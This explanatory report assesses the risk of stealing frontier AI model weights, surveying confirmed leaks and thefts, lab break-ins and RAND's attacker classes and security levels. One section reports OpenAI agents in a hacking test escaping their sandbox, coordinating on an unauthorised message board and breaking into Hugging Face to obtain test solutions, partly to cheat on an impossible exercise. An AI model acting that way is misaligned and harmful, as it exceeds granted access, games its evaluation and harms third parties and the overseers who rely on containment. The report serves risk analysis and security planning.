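# Frontier model weight theft: judging a catastrophic risk that has no confirmed case

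## What are model weights, and what does it mean to call their theft a projected risk?

Model weights are the numbers that make an AI system work. Frontier model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the weights of one of the most capable systems of its day. The weights sit in files on the developer's computers, and anyone with a copy can run the system elsewhere, where the developer can't monitor it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that stolen weights would carry the same dangers as openly published ones, possibly with none of the mitigations, though they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Weight theft is therefore a projected risk, which governments and companies are rating before any case has been publicly confirmed.

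### What a copy contains

A language model is a very long calculation. The program turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A single unit inside a layer computes something like

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, f is a simple fixed function and the w's are weights, each of which sets how strongly one input counts. The constant b, called a bias, also comes out of training, and people who speak of stealing "the weights" normally mean the biases too. A layer that connects 10,000 inputs to 10,000 outputs already needs 100 million weights. Nobody types them in. Training runs huge amounts of text through the model and nudges the weights, over and over, so that its predictions improve a little each time. What the model has learned by the end is in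 those numbers. The code around them is small by comparison.

Mistral (2026), a French developer, lists its Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters (weights and biases). At one byte each, they fill about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. One byte is realistic because the model's predecessor, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, has 675 billion parameters in an eight-bit format, or about 675 gigabytes. At two bytes each, Mistral Large 4 would need 2.1 terabytes. The model routes each fragment of text through a few of its many sub-networks, so only 52 billion of its parameters, about 5%, are active at any one step. This reduces the computation needed to run it, but a thief would still need the whole file because the next fragment may use different sub-networks.

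Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download it. The models discussed here are mostly closed-weight, which means the developer keeps the files private and customers send requests to its servers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control all your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home.

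A thief who copies the weights avoids most of the expense of a model, which lies in producing them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, someone who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of its layers, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief does not need the training data or the research staff. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which builds a planning scenario around a state that steals weights from an American developer, says a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost in "some (though not all) cases". That qualification seems right, because a trillion-parameter model is too large to run on a laptop. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the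 risk from the largest open-weight models mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting such models takes equipment and expertise.

A stolen copy also cannot be recalled. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has nothing missing to ask for back. When weights have been published, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix. A thief who keeps the files private would be even harder to reach, because there would be no public page to take down.

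### Five events that go by one name

People say that someone "stole a model" to describe quite different acts, only some of which give anyone else the weights.

Weight theft, in the strict sense, is copying the weights without permission, whether by an outsider, an employee or a state agent. A leak happens when someone who was given access shares the weights with people who are not allowed to have them. The difference is whether the person was allowed to have the copy. An engineer who may use the weights at work but carries off a copy commits theft, while a researcher who received a copy under licence and posts it online leaks it. In both cases, someone without permission ends up with the weights themselves. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

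In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a second model to imitate the answers, without obtaining the first model's weights. The second model has its own weights, which its developer had to pay to train, and may have a different architecture. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both described the practice as "stealing" when Chinese companies trained on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. Whether or not that is a fair moral judgement, distillation is a different event from weight theft. The imitator gets some of the original's abilities, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much. Transformer acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the Chinese model Kimi K3 comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

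Another case is unauthorised use of a hosted model, in which an intruder obtains a password or access key and sends requests through the victim's account, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Criminals resell this access at the victim's expense, a business known as "LLMjacking". 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, cites an estimate from security researchers at Google and Mandiant that such fraud can cost up to $100,000 in a day. The provider can end it by cancelling the key.

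In the last event, self-copying, a model that can operate computers transfers its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control, without a human thief. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists this as one of three ways weights could end up outside a company, along with theft and the company's own decision to publish them. Whether another party then has the weights depends on who controls the receiving machine. News reports in July 2026 described OpenAI's models as "escaping", which is easy to confuse with self-copying. Those models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. But a program can act on distant computers while its weights stay on the developer's hardware, and Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* does not report that the models copied themselves anywhere.

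### Six links from attempt to harm

For a theft to hurt anyone through misuse of the model, someone has to attempt it, gain access, copy the files out, run the model, remove its safeguards and use it to do damage. The evidence for these steps varies greatly in quality, so it helps to distinguish five kinds. A *recorded event* is one that happened and was documented. A *test* recreates the step under controlled conditions, as when a company hires people to break into its own network. *Expert judgement* is an estimate from people with relevant experience. *Analogy* is applying a finding from a similar case, and *inference* is reasoning from how the technology works.

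| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone sets out to get the weights | Recorded event (an indictment, an intrusion with that evident aim); expert judgement on who would want them; analogy with other industrial espionage |
| Access | The intruder reaches a system that holds the weights | Recorded event (a disclosed breach); test (a staged break-in); expert judgement |
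| Copying | The files leave the systems where they belong | Recorded event (the files surface, or logs show the transfer); test of whether alarms catch a large transfer; inference from file size and network speed |
| Ability to run the model | The thief has the hardware, code and skill | Test; analogy with outsiders who run open-weight models of similar size; inference from hardware needs |
| Removal of safeguards | The thief makes the model stop refusing | Test on the closed model by its own developer; analogy with altered open-weight models |
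| Harmful use | Someone does damage with the model | Recorded event, if investigators can trace the damage to the copy; test of how much the model helps; expert judgement; analogy; inference |

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. In October 2026 intruders got into Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for its customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took billing records, digital keys, datasets and "other AI-related data". 林 writes that they had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. This is a recorded event at the second link, but it does not show whether the intruders took a usable model, and neither report identifies the customers' models as leading closed ones.

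Arithmetic gives another reason for care. The probability of harm by this route is a product:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access, given an attempt) × P(copying, given access) × …

and so on to the sixth link. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone makes an attempt and each of the five later links then holds nine times in ten. The chain holds 59% of the time. If each holds half the time, the figure is 3%. Someone could call every link "quite likely" in either case. The multiplication can mislead in the other direction too, since a cautious analyst who gives each of many steps a middling number will get a tiny product even where a determined thief could simply try again.

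The fifth link needs explaining because developers use two kinds of safeguards. Some operate outside the model, such as filters on the company's servers that check inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for abuse. CBS News reports, for example, that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A stolen file doesn't include these safeguards, so the thief doesn't have to remove them. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests. That training is stored in the weights and is copied with them, but a thief can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples.

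The analogy with open-weight models is strong here. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the term used in the field for a model that no longer refuses requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that others can pass on an altered version, so only one person needs the skill to make it. But fine-tuning that merely removes refusals cannot bring out knowledge the model never had, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data resists misuse better than safeguards added later.

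Some harms don't need all six links. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the harms of theft that a rival state could wipe out years of technological advantage, intensifying the race between countries. A state that wanted to catch up could leave the safeguards in place.

### Rating a harm before its first case

A *projected harm* is one that people infer from a mechanism, a test or an analogy, with no record that it has happened. An *observed precondition* is a condition that must hold before the harm can occur and that someone has observed, such as a breach at a company that holds weights. It is easy to confuse the two in conversation and go from "hackers have already got into AI companies" to "so theft is already happening". Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and they class poor cybersecurity as a *risk factor*, a condition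 that makes harm more likely or more severe. By their definitions, the harm can still be a projection even when a breach is well documented.

Ratings of this sort are common in ordinary life. Suppose a fire inspector finds a chained exit and bad wiring in a new theatre that has never had a fire. Those faults are observed preconditions, and deaths in a fire are the projected harm. Nobody would call her unscientific for recording that harm before the theatre opens.

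Her report might contain three ratings. *Severity*, in the conditional sense that matters for weight theft, is how bad a fire would be if one broke out. With 600 people inside and one exit chained, it would be very bad, however unlikely. The *time horizon* is the period in which she expects a specified event to happen. A fire might come at any point in the next thirty years, while the deaths would follow it within minutes. The gap between stealing weights and causing damage with them could be much longer, because a thief may need months to get the model running or may hold it in reserve, so "within two years" means little unless the speaker says whether it refers to the theft or the damage. *Consensus* is how far the experts agree on a particular claim. Three inspectors could all accept that a fire would kill people and still disagree completely about how likely one is, so a report that "the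 experts agree about the danger" needs to specify which claim they agree on.

Formal methods for judging risk include the risk matrix, which places a danger on a grid by its likelihood and impact, and the Delphi method, which uses a series of questionnaires to draw out a consensus from a panel of experts. Neither method creates evidence, and the experts on a panel may agree only because they have all read the same few reports.

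The comparison with the theatre is also imperfect, because other theatres have burned and the inspector can look up how often that happens and how many people die. No such record exists for the theft of a leading closed model, and Bengio and colleagues say that evidence is still lacking for measuring the severity, prevalence and timeframe of emerging AI risks.

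## Has a theft of model weights ever been confirmed?

At least one theft of model weights has been confirmed, but nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model. In October 2022 an intruder stole the weights of a small anime image generator from the company NovelAI, and within days other people were running it at home. Two language models had also leaked by early 2024, apparently through people who were authorized to have them. In November 2026 the hosting company Fireworks AI acknowledged that intruders had accessed some customers' unfinished models.

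Bengio and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft, but their report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and risks that arise at the frontier of what those systems can do. NovelAI's anime generator falls outside both limits, so that case doesn't contradict their statement, though the statement would be wrong if applied to AI models of every kind. It also describes the position in December 2025, ten months before the Fireworks breaches.

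The victim, a court or a government can confirm a theft by acknowledging it. The stolen files can also turn up, and anyone with suitable hardware can then check what they are. This second kind of proof matters because companies often disclose very little about a break-in.

### The NovelAI theft

NovelAI, which sells subscriptions to a writing assistant, added a generator of anime-style pictures at the start of October 2022. A few days later it announced that someone had broken into its GitHub repositories and that proprietary software and source code had leaked. By then a large download containing the image model's weights and code was circulating on the forum 4chan. The company's announcement confirmed the break-in, and people who ran the leaked files on their own computers confirmed that the weights were genuine. With the same prompt and the right settings, they got practically the same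 picture as a paying customer, which a different model would not have produced.

This was weight theft in the strict sense, because an outsider copied a complete model. The model was easy to run because its weights took up only a few gigabytes and worked on a gaming graphics card. NovelAI had made it by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could already download. The known damage was commercial. NovelAI lost exclusive use of a model it had paid to develop, and hobbyists blended the weights into their own free models.

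The case is useful for judging frontier model theft mainly as a documented example of a copy that the owner could not recall. It is poor evidence of how much harm such a theft would do, because the stolen model gave people little they couldn't have produced from Stable Diffusion with some effort.

The case became clear so quickly because somebody published the files. If the intruder had kept them private, outsiders would have known only that NovelAI had lost some software.

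### Two leaks from people with access

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. Together the four models had about 118 billion parameters, which take up roughly 236 gigabytes at two bytes each. Researchers could apply for a copy of the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on 4chan. Meta did not dispute that the files were real. It said that some people had tried to get around its approval process and that it would keep sharing the model with researchers. It later asked websites to take copies down.

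Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the link. Meta had already sent the weights to a number of outsiders, so most likely one of them passed the files on, which would make this a leak. If the person obtained the files by deception, "theft" would be the better word.

LLaMA came close to being a frontier model. Meta's researchers reported that the largest version could compete with the best language models Google had described in print, but OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak. Programmers soon got the smaller versions running on laptops. In June 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to warn that the leaked model could help people commit fraud, write malicious software and harass others. The public record contains no major incident that investigators have traced to the leaked copy. Tracing one would be difficult,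 because Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July. The company evidently did not think the first release had gone badly enough to stop releasing models.

The second leak involved a Mistral model. In late January 2024, an anonymous account on Hugging Face posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu". Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral was selling, and argued about whether someone had stolen it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He said it was an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The posted copy was compressed, with each weight stored less precisely to save space, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model.

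Miqu is therefore a leak confirmed by its owner. Some users rated it close to the best models of the day, though Mensch called it old. He left the files up and suggested, apparently as a joke, that whoever had posted them might consider crediting Mistral. His response suggests that Mistral saw little commercial loss in this copy, but it is weak evidence about danger.

RAND counts one leak, or arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, and is probably referring to these cases. Nobody had to defeat the developer's own defences in either case, because Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to other organisations. Keeping the weights secret then depended on everyone who worked at those organisations.

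### What happened at Fireworks AI

Fireworks is the hardest case to classify, because the company has confirmed that intruders reached weights without making clear whether they took them.

Fireworks AI found on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the company's first notice described access to keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored with it, and at that point Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data. A second intrusion followed on 24 October, after a security failure at an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The intruder got into those machines through the provider and ran a program on them. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day, and after 25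 October it saw no further successful intrusion into the systems that serve its customers.

On 9 November the company published a more serious account. In Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), two Bloomberg reporters quote it as saying that, for a limited set of accounts, the early-October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". David describes the last item as "incomplete model weights", and 杨 also calls the weights unfinished. The change within a month is a good reason not to treat a first notice as final. As far as anyone can tell, Fireworks did not lie in October but had not yet found the evidence.

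The reports describe the intrusion differently and don't establish whether the intruders copied the weights. David writes that the attacker "reached" them. 杨 writes in a sub-heading that they leaked, but in the paragraph below it only that someone accessed them illegally. Greig first writes that criminals stole "AI-specific data" and later that they "gained access" to datasets and other AI-related data, but he doesn't mention weights. The Russian business outlet Инк counts model weights among the compromised information and omits the word "incomplete". All four reports retell what Fireworks disclosed, so they aren't independent evidence that the weights were copied. The careful reading is that the intruders had access to the weights and may have copied them.

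"Incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model had not finished training, in which case it may still run properly but be less capable than its maker intended. Or it could mean that the intruders reached only some of the model's files, in which case they might have nothing that works. 杨 later calls the weights "semi-finished", which favours the first reading, but the term is a journalist's paraphrase of the company's account.

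No report identifies the owners of the models. Fireworks AI invites customers to train open models on their own data through *Fireworks Training* and then run them on its service, and Greig quotes Notion, the workspace company, as saying that it used Fireworks to serve open-weight models. Judging from what Fireworks sells, the most likely victims are customers who were adapting a publicly downloadable model to their own work, though this inference could be wrong about a particular customer. A thief would gain only the adaptation, which may be valuable to a competitor, because the underlying model was already public.

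The intruders also don't look like people who were hunting for weights. Fireworks attributes the activity to a criminal group that makes money from reselling access to AI models, and 杨 reports that access tokens were its target. Most of the documented damage came through keys and personal data. David sets out what three customers have disclosed:

- Uber traced the exposure of drivers' licence details to its provider's credentials, and its alarms never went off. Инк puts the number of drivers whom Uber is notifying at almost 150,000.
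- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that a key it had given Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Passwords in those records led to a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours.
- Notion found transcripts of conversations with its AI feature in the exposed data.

David adds that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Either way, a breach at a company that holds weights caused serious harm, and none of that harm depended on anyone running a stolen model.

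Side by side, the four cases look like this:

| Case | What got out | Who or what confirms it | Theft or leak | Standing of the model | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | A complete image model and source code | The company confirmed the break-in; the files work | Theft by an outsider | Small and specialised, built on an open model | Loss of exclusive use |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Complete language models in four sizes | Meta did not dispute it; the files work | Probably a leak | Near the frontier; Meta shared it with approved researchers | No major incident publicly traced to it |
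| Miqu, January 2024 | A compressed copy of a complete language model | Mistral's chief executive | Leak by a customer's employee | Capable but already old, built on Llama 2 | No major incident publicly traced to it |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | "Incomplete" weights, reached and possibly copied | The company confirmed access | Intrusion; copying of weights unproven | Unnamed; probably customers' versions of open models | Considerable, through keys and personal data |

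If Fireworks eventually finds that the intruders copied the weights, the incident will count as a confirmed theft, like the one at NovelAI. Even then, none of the confirmed thefts in the table would involve a leading closed model.

### Why distillation doesn't belong in the table

The accusations that have attracted most attention in 2026 concern distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation doesn't copy the weights, so these accusations would not confirm a weight theft even if they were proven. In September eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported a warning from three American security agencies that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which are all leading closed models. Anthropic has made similar accusations,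 including that operators tied to Alibaba sent 28.8 million queries to Claude, by Anthropic's own count.

Newspapers have understandable reasons for calling this theft. The developers forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a rival, so a company that does it on this scale is taking something the seller refused to sell. A competitor may also gain abilities that the original developer spent a great deal to produce. "Theft" is short enough for a headline, and senior American officials have used the same language.

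Those 28.8 million queries returned only text, however. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long (an illustrative figure; tokens are the fragments in which a language model produces text), the operators would have about 29 billion tokens, or somewhere over 100 gigabytes. They can't work backwards from this text to Claude's weights, because a great many different sets of weights would give much the same answers. If they train their own model on the text, it will be better in the areas they asked about and may be no better elsewhere.

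Queries can sometimes reveal a small part of a model's weights. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, recovered one layer from each of two small, old OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries. OpenAI had agreed to the experiment, and it and Google then changed their services to make such recovery harder. One layer isn't a working model. Even if everything the accusers allege is true, the campaigns they describe transferred no model.

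The campaigns are some evidence of a motive to steal weights, since they suggest that several companies badly want the leading models' capabilities. They may also hint that those companies did not have the weights when they sent the queries, because someone who already had a copy of Claude would have little reason to send millions of requests to Anthropic's servers and risk getting caught. I wouldn't rely much on that second inference for governments, which could hold a copy and keep it from their own companies.

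### Khanna's letters and the "few known cases"

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their model weights illegally, and for details of their defences. According to Reuters reporter Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna warned that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click. Both warnings are projections rather than reports of actual thefts.

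Alper also writes that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. "Few" normally means more than none, but this need not contradict Bengio and colleagues, because her wording doesn't require that a frontier model was stolen. She names no case, and the phrase covers models of every kind, so NovelAI alone would partly justify it. Her definition of weights also includes the code that makes a model work as well as the parameters, so a theft of source code might count even if the parameters weren't taken.

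The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters. Full answers would be useful because Khanna asked about attempted as well as successful thefts, and companies have little reason to announce attempts they stop. But a member of the minority party normally can't compel a company to answer on his own, and an answer given to Congress in confidence would not add to the public record.

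### Do criminals sell frontier weights?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, has claimed that criminals trade stolen frontier weights. If so, thefts have already happened and the official statement is out of date. The claim needs to identify a particular model and offer some way to check it. A buyer or investigator could run the files and compare the answers with those of the developer's own service, much as users did with NovelAI's pictures, or the developer could admit the loss. No publicly known file or admission supports the claim. An advertisement on a criminal forum would not be enough, because a seller can pass off an altered open-weight model, or resold access to a hosted one, as a stolen original.

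The trade in stolen access is much better documented. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports the findings of investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant. Some criminals break into companies and steal their keys, and others pool the stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google's investigators think Jet Night can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers used a single victim's keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars.

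Jet Night has also announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. These outages suggest that the service relies on other people's servers rather than its own copy of the weights, since a seller with a copy of a frontier model could keep running it after the keys were cancelled.

Investigators who study cheap subscriptions would be unlikely to notice if a thief sold frontier weights privately to a single rich buyer, or kept them. So a trade in weights remains possible, but the claim that one exists is unsupported and should not be recorded as a known theft.

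### The limits of "no confirmed theft"

In early December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had found serious risks to both companies' models from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers. Reuters could not independently verify the report, which concerns how well the companies could resist a theft and does not allege that one has taken place.

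As of early December 2026, no victim, court or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed-weight frontier model's weights, and no stolen files had publicly surfaced to prove one. The shorter claim "no confirmed theft" is true only with these limits. Without "frontier", NovelAI would be a counterexample. "Closed-weight" excludes models that their developers publish or share. "Theft" excludes distillation, stolen keys, and the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, assuming that an approved recipient did pass LLaMA on. "Publicly" is needed because a developer or an intelligence agency may know of a case and have said nothing, and a thief may have left no trace. The date is needed because accounts can change quickly, as when Fireworks revised its own after only a month.

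## How close have intruders come, and how hard would a theft be?

Intruders have got into the messages, email, documents and source code of companies that hold frontier model weights, but they are not publicly known to have reached the weights of a leading closed model. Most of these break-ins were in office systems, and a developer can keep its weights in a separate store with its own defences, so the break-ins are limited evidence of how hard a theft would be. The main structured estimate of that difficulty is from RAND, whose experts judged in 2024 that the most capable states would probably succeed at most of the individual steps towards the weights, at least against a company with ordinary security.

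### Break-ins at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the intruder took details of how the company designed its technology but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

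Someone who read the forum might have learned how to build a better model, but would still have had to train it, since employees don't post model weights in discussion threads. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes a commentator who worries that more sophisticated attackers could leave hidden access inside an AI company and later use it to disrupt the business. Nobody has publicly reported that this happened at OpenAI.

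At Microsoft, a breach of office email led to the theft of access to source code and internal systems. From late November 2023, a group that the American government links to Russian foreign intelligence read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders and of employees in its security and legal teams. Microsoft noticed the breach in January 2024 and announced that month that it had no evidence of access to customers' systems, source code or AI systems. In March, less than two months after that announcement, it reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its cloud, so it had frontier weights that could be stolen. It has not publicly withdrawn its statement about AI systems.

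Linwei Ding used his access as a software engineer at Google to upload confidential documents to a personal account for about a year from May 2022, while secretly working with technology companies in China. Google found the uploads in December 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, none of which concerned model weights. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

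This case is the best proven of the three because a jury heard the evidence. It shows that an employee of a leading developer could copy AI secrets for months before anyone noticed. It is weaker evidence about weight theft, partly because the thousands of pages Ding took would fill perhaps a gigabyte at most, a thousandth of the terabyte that a model's weights might fill. Google also had to let its engineers read technical documents, while few employees need to copy a whole model.

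### Testers and uninvited users

Companies also authorise outsiders to test their security by attacking them. In one such test in July 2026, the security firm Hacktron reached the repository that holds OpenAI's code but not the weights. A code repository is closer to the weights than a discussion forum is, because it can contain the software that runs the models and clues about how the company's other systems fit together.

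This test doesn't show that the weights were safe. Stopping at the code would be evidence of good protection only if the testers met a barrier they couldn't cross, and they may instead have reached the limit of what the client allowed them to try.

In October 2026 it emerged that a red team, a group that simulates attacks to find weaknesses, had gained access to Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its employees use. This resembles the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. Employees discuss research and sometimes share passwords on such services, so access can help an attacker get further. The red team's access did not extend to model weights.

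Third parties have also gained access to Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model with the help of information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The article relays a Bloomberg report that the lapse may have exposed several of the company's other models. "Exposed" seems to mean that people could send the models requests, not that they had a copy of the weights.

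### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most detailed public account of an intrusion into a frontier developer's research systems describes a July 2026 incident in which the intruders were the developer's own agents. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack, and it had made them less likely to refuse such work. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI disclosed that month that they had worked through its research environment until they reached a machine with access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to get them.

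OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. On 26 May an unreleased research model found and exploited a flaw in a file repository connected to the test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

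OpenAI began another round of experiments on 8 July. Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Many had been given an impossible exercise by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and reached the production database that held the solutions, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had done this until a week after the attack.

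The agents broke into a company that holds model weights, since Hugging Face stores its customers' models, including private ones. But Hugging Face found that the only customer property they accessed was a set of exercise solutions in five datasets, according to its technical report, which is quoted in Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026). The agents also reached an environment that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

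No public account describes the agents copying weights from any of these places. They were looking for the answers to a test, so the fact that they didn't take a model isn't evidence that they couldn't have. However, an agent normally runs its commands on separate computers from those that hold the model's weights, and controlling the computers that run its commands doesn't automatically give access to the weights.

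For judging the risk of theft, the slow detection matters more than the cleverness of the attack, because a human thief in the same systems might have had just as long to work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its production systems, which serve customers, would have identified the activity as unsafe. Monitoring was weaker in research. The conclusion is only partly reassuring, because weights are not kept only in production. RAND lists the research environment among five settings where a developer has to protect them, since researchers also work with fully trained models.

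Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the episode proves little about frontier models. He believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if someone equipped it for the job, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's test environments were more secure. If he is right, the incident is less alarming as evidence of what the newest models can do, but it makes theft more worrying because a thief could break in without one.

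### What RAND's experts were asked

None of these incidents shows how hard it would be to steal a frontier model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, is still the most systematic attempt to estimate this. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could make progress towards the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. The categories cover unauthorised programs, stolen passwords, flaws in the systems that control access, routes around the main defences, attacks specific to AI, isolated networks, physical entry, suppliers, and people who could be bribed or threatened. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other kinds of target.

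RAND's list is slightly broader than weight theft itself. It also covers mimicking a model, so one of the 38 entries is distillation.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources an operation can draw on. It also defined five security levels, each describing the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | What the operation can draw on | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
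|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
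| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company at SL1 has little more than good commercial software and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2 it keeps the weights on a limited number of monitored servers. At SL3 it also gives fewer people access to the weights and requires them to use software that hinders copying. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND presents the measures as a starting point for security teams, not a formal standard, and a system that meets a level can "likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop.

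RAND interviewed 32 people to estimate what each class could do. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider information security industry, and fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts gave estimates, suggested changes to the provisional scores, and then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the 38 vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes each published score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. It also set aside any opinion that documented attacks contradicted.

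The scores run from 1 to 5, in steps of 20 percentage points. A 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, a 3 means 40 to 60%, and a 5 means more than 80%. These examples show the range:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a previously unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
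| Finding a less well protected copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
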